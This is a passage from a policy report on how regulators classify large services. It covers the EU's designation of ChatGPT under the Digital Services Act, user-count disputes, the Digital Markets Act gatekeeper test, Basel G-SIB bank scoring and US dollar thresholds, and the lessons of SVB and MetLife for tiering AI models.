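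Most of the other duties are easier to apply. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT will spread illegal content or harm minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. Several of these risks resemble the reach risks that Röttger and colleagues describe, such as a slant in political answers. An outside auditor checks OpenAI's compliance every year, and approved researchers can request internal data. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, so OpenAI must also publish an archive of them. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. The amount of compute used to train ChatGPT's models played no part in whether these duties applied.

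### Whether ordinary chat is covered

Many conversations with ChatGPT never involve the web. The model may answer a request for help with a letter, for example, on its own. OpenAI's count leaves out people who use ChatGPT only in this way, and it is unclear whether the designation covers their conversations. According to MLex, a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps in regulation. Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, told Politico that the Commission could designate either the search function alone or the whole product, as PYMNTS reports. OpenAI would face much more extensive duties if the designation covered the whole product.

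The Commission had not published the decision itself when Mast commented on it in early September, and its announcement names ChatGPT without dividing it into parts. Earlier designations support a narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public.

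The Commission's guidance on marketplaces could support a broader reading. If a shop displays its own and outside sellers' goods on the same pages, every visitor counts as a recipient of the platform. ChatGPT similarly offers search and conversation in one window. But the comparison is imperfect, because visitors to such a shop see outside sellers' goods automatically, while ChatGPT users see search results only if they trigger a web search. Users who never do so do not meet the definition of an active recipient of a search engine.

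The risk duties may cover chat even if the Commission designated only search. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. This seems the more promising route, since the Commission would not have to show that conversation is a form of search. The outcome matters because emotional reliance on a chatbot or a steady political slant can develop in conversations that involve no web search.

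The Commission will probably treat other AI assistants that search the web the same way once they have enough users. Its published reasoning would not cover a chatbot without web access, even one with 100 million users in the EU.

### Self-reported figures near the threshold

The Commission designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT. Reddit had reported at most 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, and Roblox had estimated 46.6 million. The Commission notes on its list of designated services that the companies supply these figures and that including them does not mean it accepts the companies' methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

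Roblox would have been below the threshold if it had found a reason to exclude another 3.5 percent of its users from the count, for instance as bots or duplicates. Reddit would have had to exclude more than a fifth, and ChatGPT more than 70 percent. An error of a few million users could therefore change Roblox's classification but not ChatGPT's.

Errors can be much larger than that, as the dispute over Stripchat shows. Its operator, Technius, reported about 31 million recipients for the six months to February 2023. It had removed duplicate visits from different devices, then cut the total by a further 49 percent to exclude people who looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the figure before this last step already excluded such visits sufficiently. It used a count of about 62 million and designated the site in December 2023. Technius later recalculated the figure for the same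 months as about 37 million.

The General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the judges considered only the data available when the Commission made its decision, which excluded the later figure. They also held that although the Commission has never prescribed a counting method, it may reject a company's method if it gives sufficient reasons. A 49 percent cut to the 2026 counts would leave Reddit with about 29 million users and Roblox with about 24 million, both well below the threshold, while ChatGPT would still have 81 million.

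The online fashion retailer Zalando lost a similar case in 2025. It sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part makes it a platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated about 30 million recipients from the value of the outside sellers' sales. Euronews (2025) reports that the court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million visitors because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the outside sellers' listings. Zalando said it would appeal. Companies with poor records therefore risk a higher count, which partly offsets their incentive to report a low one. OpenAI can presumably tell which answers involved a web search, so the Commission could not easily use the same argument to count everyone who uses ChatGPT.

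### The gatekeeper test in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for gatekeepers, combines user counts with a test of the company's size. Article 3 presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- The company had at least €7.5 billion in annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
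- The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- The service reached both of these user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

The DSA has no financial threshold, because a popular service can affect elections or children whether or not it makes a profit. Wikipedia, for example, is in the DSA's upper tier, although the non-profit foundation that runs it has far less than €7.5 billion in turnover. The DMA deals with market power, and its financial and duration conditions exclude small companies and services that have only recently become popular.

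ChatGPT was not subject to the DMA when the Commission designated it under the DSA. The DMA does not list generative AI as a category, but it does cover search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched. ChatGPT would probably have enough business users, since the DMA, unlike the DSA, counts businesses whose websites are in a search engine's index. The three-year condition is harder to meet because ChatGPT search passed 45 million users only during 2025. On its published counts, it could not meet the condition before the end of 2027. The Commission can designate a company sooner, but only after a market investigation.

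### What a count of one service misses

Neither the DSA nor the DMA measures the reach of individual models. ChatGPT runs on several models, and OpenAI's figure of 185.6 million does not show how many people used each one. When OpenAI replaces a model, the new one can gain millions of users in a day while the count for the service stays the same.

Apps that other companies build on a model cause the opposite problem. Suppose a developer's own chat service has 30 million monthly users in the EU, and four other companies each run an app with 20 million EU users on the same model. Up to 110 million people then use the model, but none of the five services reaches 45 million. The developer may not have to publish a count for the four apps, because ten Thije and van Hoboken conclude that cloud services are probably not online platforms when they serve as infrastructure for other websites. The AI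 Act's criterion of 10,000 business users applies to the model itself, but meeting it has no automatic effect.

A model can also come under the DSA because a designated service has built it in. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. X, which includes Grok, was already in the upper tier, so the Commission did not have to count Grok's own users before opening an investigation into Grok in January 2026. The same model in a smaller company's app would not be subject to the upper-tier duties.

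The largest gap is that, as under the Korean and Chinese rules, nobody counts people who run downloaded weights on their own computers. A model with 50 million such users in the EU would have no recipients under the DSA.

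## How bank regulators score size and cross-border activity

The EU's platform laws count only users inside the EU, but bank regulators also measure international reach. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began to identify banks whose failure would damage the world economy, called global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). They require these banks to hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Business outside a bank's home country has a fifth of the weight in the score used to identify G-SIBs.

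The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from many countries, designs the scoring method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks every November. It named the first banks in 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Committee's decisions have no legal force, according to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so the method depends on its members' commitment to apply it in their own countries.

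### The sample and the thirteen indicators

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The Basel Committee sets out the method in the *Global systemically important banks* chapter of its rulebook, which applies the score to a whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries.

Each year the Committee takes a sample made up of the 75 largest banks in the world, the banks on the previous year's list, and any others that national supervisors add. Every bank in the sample reports 13 indicators, which fall into five categories. Each category has a weight of 20 percent:

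- Size has a single indicator, total exposures, which covers the bank's assets and some commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity has two, at 10 percent each: the bank's claims outside its home country, such as loans to foreign companies, and its liabilities there, such as foreign deposits.
- Interconnectedness has three, at 6.67 percent each: what other financial institutions owe the bank, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
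- Substitutability reflects how hard it would be for customers to find another provider. The securities a bank looks after for clients and the payments it processes count for 6.67 percent each. The share and bond issues it underwrites and its trading volume count for 3.33 percent each.
- Complexity has three, at 6.67 percent each: the face value of derivatives that the bank has agreed directly with another party instead of on an exchange, assets without an observable market price ("Level 3" assets), and securities that it holds for trading or may sell.

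The Committee gives two reasons for scoring foreign business separately from size. If a bank with wide international reach fails, its losses spread to more countries, and their authorities find it harder to coordinate a rescue or wind-down.

The cross-jurisdictional indicators compare a bank's foreign business with that of other banks, not with its own domestic business. Suppose the banks in the sample have €20 trillion in foreign claims altogether. A small bank that does 90 percent of its lending abroad, worth €90 billion, has 0.45 percent of the total. A large bank that does 20 percent of its lending abroad, worth €600 billion, has 3 percent. The large bank scores higher even though a smaller share of its lending is foreign. This is because the score is meant to reflect the harm a bank's failure would cause, and the large bank's failure would hurt more people abroad.

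### From euros to a surcharge

The Committee converts each amount into euros and calculates the bank's share of the sample total in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's foreign claims thus scores 300 on that indicator. The indicator scores in a category are averaged according to their weights, and the overall score is the plain average of the five categories, rounded to a whole number:

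overall score = (size + cross-jurisdictional activity + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5

The one exception is substitutability. The Committee found in 2013 that this category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities. It therefore capped the category at 500 points, so substitutability can add no more than 100 points to the overall score.

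A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB. Regulators divide scores from 130 upward into "buckets" 100 points wide, and each bucket has a capital surcharge, set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The table combines these ranges with the surcharges and banks in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), which reproduces the list the FSB published on 25 November 2026.

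| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 banks, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Santander |

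Regulators want the top bucket to stay empty, so they give it a steep surcharge to discourage the largest bank from growing into it. If a bank reached it anyway, the Committee would add more buckets of the same width, so that further growth would still require more capital.

Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that the list has had the same 29 members since 2023. Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from the second to the first. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks itself, and American rules also use fixed dollar thresholds.

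### One bank's score, before and after it expands abroad

A hypothetical bank with €2 trillion of exposures, in a sample that has €100 trillion, scores 200 points for size. It has €300 billion of the sample's €20 trillion in foreign claims and €240 billion of the sample's €16 trillion in foreign liabilities, so it scores 150 points on each.

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
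| Size | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 150, 150 | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | 210, 230, 220 | 220 |
| Substitutability | 120, 200, and at half weight 260 and 180 | 180 |
| Complexity | 300, 190, 260 | 250 |

The five category scores add up to 1,000, so their average, which is the overall score, is 200. That puts the bank in the first bucket, where the capital surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €800 billion, the bank must hold an extra €8 billion of capital.

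Now suppose the bank moves part of its lending and borrowing abroad without growing. Its foreign claims and liabilities double, and every other figure stays the same. The bank's new foreign business also enlarges the sample totals, so its cross-jurisdictional score slightly less than doubles. It now has €600 billion of foreign claims out of €20.3 trillion, which is 296 points, and the same share of foreign liabilities. The overall score is 229, and the surcharge doesn't change. If the sample totals had stayed fixed, the cross-jurisdictional score would have doubled to 300 and the overall score would have reached 230, the bottom of the second bucket.

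If the bank triples its foreign business instead, the category score rises to 437 and the overall score to 257. That puts it in the second bucket and raises its extra capital requirement from €8 billion to €12 billion. International reach can therefore move a bank into a higher tier by itself, but only if it changes a lot, because the category counts for only a fifth of the overall score. A bank with no points in the other four categories would need 6.5 percent of the sample's foreign business to become a G-SIB.

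The Spanish bank Santander is above the cut-off only because of its foreign business. OKdiario's *Santander gana peso en la banca mundial* (2026) gives its overall score as 208, based on figures for the end of 2025. It scored 493 for cross-jurisdictional activity but only 178 for size and 166 for complexity. Without the points for foreign business, its overall score would be about 109, below the cut-off. A test of size alone would rank Santander well behind banks that do most of their business in one large country.

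### Where supervisors may depart from the score

Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 to the list, or put a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates. The Basel Committee expects this to be rare. Supervisors must base the decision on the damage the bank's failure would do and document their reasons with verifiable evidence. They may use additional indicators or facts that are hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring. They may not lower a score because the bank's home country has good procedures for winding up banks.

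The standard of proof for adjusting a bank's capital requirement depends on who proposes the change. The bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the requirement than to raise it. Authorities in other countries need a stronger justification to raise it, and they must also consider the views of the home supervisor and of the main countries where the bank operates. The Committee bases this rule on its role of setting minimum standards. The rule is also useful in practice because a government may want to protect its own large bank or burden a foreign competitor.

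Something similar could happen with AI models. The country where a developer has its headquarters might argue for a lower tier, while a country with many users but no large developers might argue for a higher one. A rule requiring more evidence when a country's proposal serves its own interests would let both take part without letting either decide the tier alone.

### A score that depends on other banks

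Because the score consists of shares, it depends on other banks' business as well as the bank's own. If every bank in the sample doubles its foreign lending, no bank's score changes. A bank that stays the same size gets a higher score if the others shrink. The Committee converts amounts at the exchange rate on 31 December, so a stronger dollar raises the scores of banks that do most of their business in dollars and lowers the scores of the rest.

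Scoring by share has the advantage of keeping the tier from expanding as the industry grows. All the scores in a sample add up to at most 10,000, so no more than 76 banks could reach 130 at once. But a fixed amount, such as the AI Act's compute threshold, brings in more models every year as training runs get larger, unless the Commission raises it.

This stability can be a defect when harm depends on the number of people affected. Suppose ten chat services have 20 million users each, and a few years later have 200 million each. Every service still has a tenth of the total, but a political slant in any one of them now reaches ten times as many people. A threshold based on shares would suit a regulator who can examine only a limited number of models, while a fixed number of users would suit one who wants the duties to depend on the amount of harm.

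Scoring banks by their shares of a total also requires someone to collect figures from all of them. A bank can't calculate its score from its own accounts alone, so the Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and every bank's indicators. National authorities must also require every bank with exposures above €200 billion to disclose its 13 indicators, even if it is not in the sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reports that raising the threshold to €350 billion would shrink this additional group by 60 percent.

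### What counts as a border

A loan from a bank in Paris to a company in Frankfurt counts as cross-jurisdictional, while a loan from New York to Los Angeles counts as domestic, even though the distance is much greater. European banks therefore score higher on cross-jurisdictional activity than American banks do. In an earlier assessment, this category made up 30.8 percent of the total scores of large EU and Swiss banks, a much larger share than for large American banks, according to *Cross-border risks drive European G-Sib scores*.

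European officials had a good argument against this treatment. The countries of the European banking union, mainly those that use the euro, have put their largest banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank (ECB) and have common rules for winding them up. The Committee scores foreign business partly because many authorities must coordinate when a bank fails, and the union's members have already done much of that work. The Committee's other reason still holds, because losses in Paris can spread to Frankfurt whoever supervises the bank.

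The Committee completed a review of the question in May 2022 and did not change the formula. Instead, it agreed to recognise the union through supervisory judgement, using a parallel set of scores (ECB, 2022). These scores treat business between countries of the union as domestic, and a bank gets credit for 66 percent of the resulting reduction in its score, according to *EU G-Sibs’ score win is political boost, but no panacea*.

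For example, suppose a bank scores 240 under the normal method and 220 if its business inside the union counts as domestic. Its score falls by 66 percent of the 20-point difference, about 13 points, to 227. The bank drops from the second bucket to the first, and its surcharge falls from 1.5 to 1 percent.

Few banks gained much from the change. *Handful of EU banks reap benefits from domestic exposure carve-out* reports that BNP Paribas, ING and UniCredit accounted for more than three-quarters of the total reduction in scores among the 17 EU banks in the first assessment under the new treatment. Only BNP Paribas ended up with a lower surcharge, and *EU exposures carve-out cuts BNPP’s G-Sib surcharge once more* found the same a year later. The other banks' scores fell too little to move them into a lower bucket. BNP Paribas's surcharge went back up to 2 percent in the 2026 list.

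The Financial Services Forum, an association of the largest American banks, criticized how the Committee made the change. In *The unlevel playing field gets even steeper*, it complains that no detailed proposal was published for comment and that the method was still unclear after the decision. The association's members compete with the banks that benefited, but the complaint about procedure is fair. A new definition of "foreign" changes which banks face stricter requirements, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a new threshold.

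An AI threshold that counted users "abroad" would have the same problem. A French developer with 30 million users in France and 60 million in the rest of the EU would have 60 million foreign users, while a Californian developer with 30 million users in California and 60 million in other states would have none. If the aim is to find models that several authorities have to deal with, the EU should probably count as one jurisdiction for AI Act duties that the European Commission enforces, and as 27 for matters that member states handle.

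### Shrinking for the day of the count

Most of the indicators are amounts on the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank can let contracts expire in December, report a lower figure and sign new contracts in January, which regulators call window dressing. The bank then holds too little capital for its size during the rest of the year.

The gain from a small reduction depends on how close a bank is to the edge of a bucket. The invented bank above has a derivatives score of 300, which contributes 20 points to its total. If it alone cuts its derivatives by a tenth at the end of the year, its total falls by about 2 points. That would not change its required capital if its total were 200, but a fall from 231 to 229 would move it into a lower bucket and reduce its required capital by €4 billion.

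*Is Window Dressing By Banks Systemically Important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) looks for window dressing by tracing the scores of a large sample of EU banks around their supervisory reporting dates. A dip in December does not prove that banks are avoiding the surcharge, because customers may do less business over the holidays and banks may have other reasons to look smaller in their annual accounts. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) therefore treats window dressing and seasonal patterns as two separate sources of distortion in year-end data.

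In March 2024, Naylor, Corrias and Welz used data that supervisors collected from banks in a quantitative impact study to estimate that the G-SIB framework causes about half of the year-end fall in the face value of privately agreed derivatives. That half is €30 trillion, or around 5 percent of global activity. The effect on risk is much smaller than these figures suggest, because face value greatly exceeds what the parties could lose. But the fall is large enough to make the year-end total a poor guide to the rest of the year, and Naylor and colleagues warn that the banks' withdrawal may also make markets more volatile.

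A bank's score depends on its share of the total across banks, so if all banks cut their derivatives by the same 5 percent, the shares don't change and nobody's surcharge falls. A bank gains only if it cuts more than the others, and if it doesn't cut while the others do, its score rises. Banks close to the edge of a bucket therefore have a reason to shrink in December even if they only want to stay in it.

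The Basel Committee proposed in 2024 to replace year-end values with averages over the year. Its consultation considered daily, month-end and quarter-end values and favoured daily ones. If a bank holds €100 billion of an asset until it cuts the holding to €80 billion on 31 December, the year-end figure is €80 billion. The average is €95 billion using quarter-ends, about €98 billion using month-ends, and almost exactly €100 billion using daily values. With quarter-ends, the bank could still report €80 billion by shrinking on four days a year. With daily values, it would have to be smaller all year, which is what regulators want from a bank with a lower surcharge.

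Three banking associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. Their members would have to report more data, and some would need more capital. The estimate by Naylor and colleagues is fairly strong evidence against them, although it attributes half of the fall in derivatives to other causes. An average corrects a misleading year-end figure whatever the bank's motive. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing and a consultation on the rest of the scoring method.

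AI developers could do something similar if users were counted on a single day, such as December 31. A developer could keep a model below a user threshold by switching its chat service to another model for the last week of December. The Digital Services Act's six-month average already makes this impractical for services. A count for individual models would also need an average, preferably of daily figures from the developer's own records. Averaging would not settle which visitors to count, which was the issue in the dispute over Stripchat.

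### What an AI regulator could borrow

The separate measure of foreign activity is the most useful part of the method for AI. Two models might each have 60 million users, one in a single country and the other across forty. If the second starts to give dangerous medical advice, forty authorities have to find out and decide what to do. If the model is available only through an API, its developer can correct it for all of them at once. But if people have downloaded the weights, each authority has to deal with the copies in its own country, so international reach probably matters more for open-weight models.

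A bank's foreign business appears in the accounts of the bank and its subsidiaries, but most of a model's foreign users may get it through hosts and app makers that the developer doesn't own. Adding up figures for the developer's whole corporate group, as California's law does with revenue, would therefore not be enough to measure the model's reach.

The main obstacle to scoring AI models this way is the data. Banks already keep audited accounts that measure everything in money. When a bank makes a loan, the borrower also records the same sum as a debt, so supervisors can check it in two places. API use leaves some of this evidence, because the developer invoices customers and they pay. But the amount paid is no better than the number of accounts as a guide to how many people use the model. Downloaded models leave no such records, because the people who run them owe the developer nothing,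 and nobody records which countries the models run in.

This gap would distort a score based on shares more than it would affect a fixed threshold. Suppose three hosted models have 100 million, 60 million and 40 million users, and an open-weight model has between 10 million and 200 million. The largest hosted model then has between 25 and 48 percent of all users, depending on a figure that its developer can't know or influence. A threshold of 50 million users would classify all three hosted models correctly and leave only the open-weight model in doubt. Until regulators can estimate the use of downloaded weights reasonably well, fixed user thresholds are the safer choice.

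The banking timetable is also too slow for AI models. The 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025, and banks that moved up have until January 2028 to meet the higher requirement. According to Portfolio, a reduction can apply at once unless the national authority delays it. A two-year delay is tolerable for banks, whose place on the list rarely changes. But a chat service can replace its model overnight, and a developer could retire a popular model before duties based on its users took effect.

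## Fixed dollar lines in banking, and how banks respond to them

American regulators also sort banks by fixed dollar thresholds. A bank can tell from its own accounts whether it has crossed one, whereas its G-SIB score depends on figures from other banks. It therefore knows how much it can still grow before stricter rules apply, and some banks limit their growth or merge in response.

### From one line to four categories

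Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Act required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with assets of $50 billion or more. These covered capital, stress tests, plans for winding up a failed group, and liquidity, meaning enough cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals. As the Federal Reserve explains, a 2018 law raised the line to $250 billion but let the central bank apply stricter standards to groups with $100 billion to $250 billion.

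The Federal Reserve used this freedom in its 2019 rule, *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (Federal Register), which divides groups with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories.

| Category | Which groups it covers |
|---|---|
| I | American G-SIBs |
| II | Other groups with at least $700 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in cross-jurisdictional activity |
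| III | Other groups with at least $250 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term borrowing from financial markets, or commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet |
| IV | All remaining groups with at least $100 billion in assets |

A single indicator is enough to move a bank into a stricter category. A bank with $180 billion in assets would normally be in Category IV, but if it has $45 billion of foreign claims and $35 billion of foreign liabilities, it falls into Category II, along with banks that have $700 billion in assets. In the hypothetical G-SIB sample used earlier, the same foreign amounts would add only about 4 points to the bank's overall score. A rule that any one indicator can trigger gives international reach far more influence than an average does.

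### Stopping short of a line, or jumping over it

Economists look for threshold avoidance by counting banks of each size. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If unusually many banks are just below a threshold and unusually few are just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, some banks have probably held back their growth.

Much of the evidence concerns another Dodd-Frank threshold, at $10 billion. Banks that crossed it faced examinations by the federal consumer protection agency, caps on their card payment fees, and annual stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found plenty of anecdotes about banks avoiding the threshold but no earlier systematic evidence.

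Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, use the distorted size distribution of American banks to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a bank stays below a line only if the rules would cost it more than the growth it gives up, so they infer the cost from the amount of bunching below it. They estimate that crossing $10 billion costs a bank the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on its annual profits, and crossing $50 billion a further 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers.

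Such a small cost can still keep a bank from growing, because the last loans it makes are usually the least profitable. Suppose a bank would earn $100 million a year at its preferred size of $10.3 billion and $99.7 million at $9.9 billion. Crossing the line would cost it $410,000 and add only $300,000 in earnings, so it stays at $9.9 billion. A bank that could profitably grow to $20 billion would cross. Bunching therefore mostly affects banks that would otherwise be slightly above the line.

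Banks' responses to a threshold can hurt borrowers. In 1995, American regulators created a two-tier evaluation under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, and put the line between the tiers at $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare how banks near the line and other banks changed after the reform. It finds that banks near the line bunched below it and slowed their growth, particularly in property and business loans. They also rejected more loan applications from low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up for the lost lending, so the evaluation reduced credit in the areas the law is meant to help.

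A rule for large banks can make banks larger, because a bank that does cross the line has a reason to cross by a wide margin. Just above the line, it pays the full cost of compliance and has little extra income to cover it. *Bright Lines*, a policy brief from the Wharton School, finds that banks approaching $10 billion in assets are significantly more likely to buy another bank, and that they pay more for it. A bank that goes from $9.5 billion to $14 billion in one purchase has $4.5 billion of new assets to help pay for compliance.

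The 2019 categories spread the stricter standards over several lines, so that crossing any one of them would cost a bank less. Bunching below $50 billion declined once that line no longer mattered, but in the years up to 2023 there were signs of bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its category

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. Most of these deposits were uninsured. The bank put most of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. SVB failed on March 10, 2023, when the group had about $212 billion in assets.

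The group had entered Category IV, the lightest, in June 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion. The average covers four quarters, so a fast-growing bank's average crosses the line later than its assets do. For example, a bank that grows by a fifth every quarter might report $80 billion, $96 billion, $115 billion and $138 billion. Its assets pass $100 billion in the third of these quarters, but its average passes it only in the fourth, when its assets are already more than a third over the line.

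The rules gave a newly classified bank time to prepare, which delayed the requirements further. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure shows when each requirement applied or would have applied.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The group enters Category IV |
| January 2022 | Monthly liquidity reports begin, and the group becomes subject to capital planning rules |
| July 2022 | The group must run its own liquidity stress tests, which it repeatedly fails |
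| December 2022 | Its short-term market funding passes $50 billion, which triggers a reduced version of the standard liquidity requirement |
| March 2023 | SVB fails |
| October 2023 | The reduced liquidity requirement would have taken effect |
| 2024 | The Federal Reserve would have run its first stress test of the group |

Under the rules before 2018, the Federal Reserve would have run that first stress test in 2020. Those rules also applied their strictest capital and liquidity requirements to any group with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure on its balance sheet. SVB's group passed the $10 billion threshold in the second quarter of 2020, but its cross-jurisdictional activity never reached the $75 billion threshold in the 2019 rule. A low threshold for international reach would therefore have brought a risky bank under strict rules almost three years before it failed.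 This would have been partly luck, since the review does not list foreign business among the causes of the failure. The Federal Reserve also concedes that the group might have limited its foreign exposure to stay below the threshold.

The older liquidity rule would have required enough liquid assets to cover withdrawals during a 30-day crisis. SVB's group would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, when the gap would have been about $14 billion. It would have met the reduced version of the rule throughout, so applying that version sooner would not have exposed the problem. The older capital rules would have counted some of the losses on the group's securities, lowering its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the required minimum.

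An extra $14 billion would not have stopped the run, because customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. A better argument for the older rules is that they might have revealed SVB's weakness earlier, through annual stress tests and published liquidity ratios. Even that is uncertain, because the official stress scenarios of those years assumed very low interest rates, and SVB got into trouble when rates rose.

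### Whether the thresholds or the supervisors failed

The 2023 review found that SVB's board and managers failed to manage their risks, and that supervisors did not see how vulnerable the bank had become and did too little about the problems they did find. It also found that the 2019 categories and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

Plenty of evidence suggests that supervisors were at fault. SVB's group had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its wider problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Congressional Research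 Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that, after the 2018 law, risk management rules still applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, yet SVB reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

Thresholds also affected how many supervisors a bank had. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the line for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. When SVB joined the large-bank programme in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, but the new team needed time to learn about a bank that was still growing fast. Even then, according to the Federal Reserve's review, SVB received fewer examination resources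 because it was in the lowest category.

Later reviews put more of the blame on supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure different view Federal Reserve OIG report* notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the relaxed thresholds for less intense supervision only for the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve released preliminary findings from a review by Starling, a consulting firm. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that the 2018 changes did not cause their delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history" and had earlier objected to Starling's ties to Randal Quarles,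 who led the Federal Reserve's supervision when it relaxed the rules.

Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add an interpretation more than new evidence. Supervisors still seem to have had enough information to act a year before the failure. The higher thresholds mattered earlier, in 2019 and 2020, when a larger team could have examined SVB before most of its growth.

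### What the government had to prove about MetLife

Assets are a poor guide to the risk posed by nonbank financial companies, because their businesses differ so much. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designate such companies one by one for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Secretary, must agree that the company's financial distress or its activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

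The Council used numbers only to choose which companies to examine. Under its 2012 guidance, a company with at least $50 billion in assets received a closer review if it also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. By the end of 2014, the Council had designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled its designation. Collyer found three faults in the decision:

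- The Council's guidance called for an assessment of how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The Council had simply assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- It had not estimated how much other firms would lose, so it could not show that the damage to the economy would be serious.
- It had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

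The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. By October 2018 the Council had also released the other three companies, including GE Capital, which it released in 2016 after the company sold most of its business. In 2019 the Council rewrote its guidance so that it would weigh costs and benefits and the likelihood of distress before designating a company, and would first try to address risky activities across a whole industry. It dropped these commitments in 2023.

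The dispute was about what a regulator must show to designate a company. If it must show only how much harm the company's failure would do, it can rely mainly on the company's size and links to others. If it must also show that failure is likely, it needs inside information, which may be hard to get before it has the power to supervise the company. The Council lost partly because it did not carry out an assessment it had promised in its own guidance.

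### Keeping a dollar line up to date

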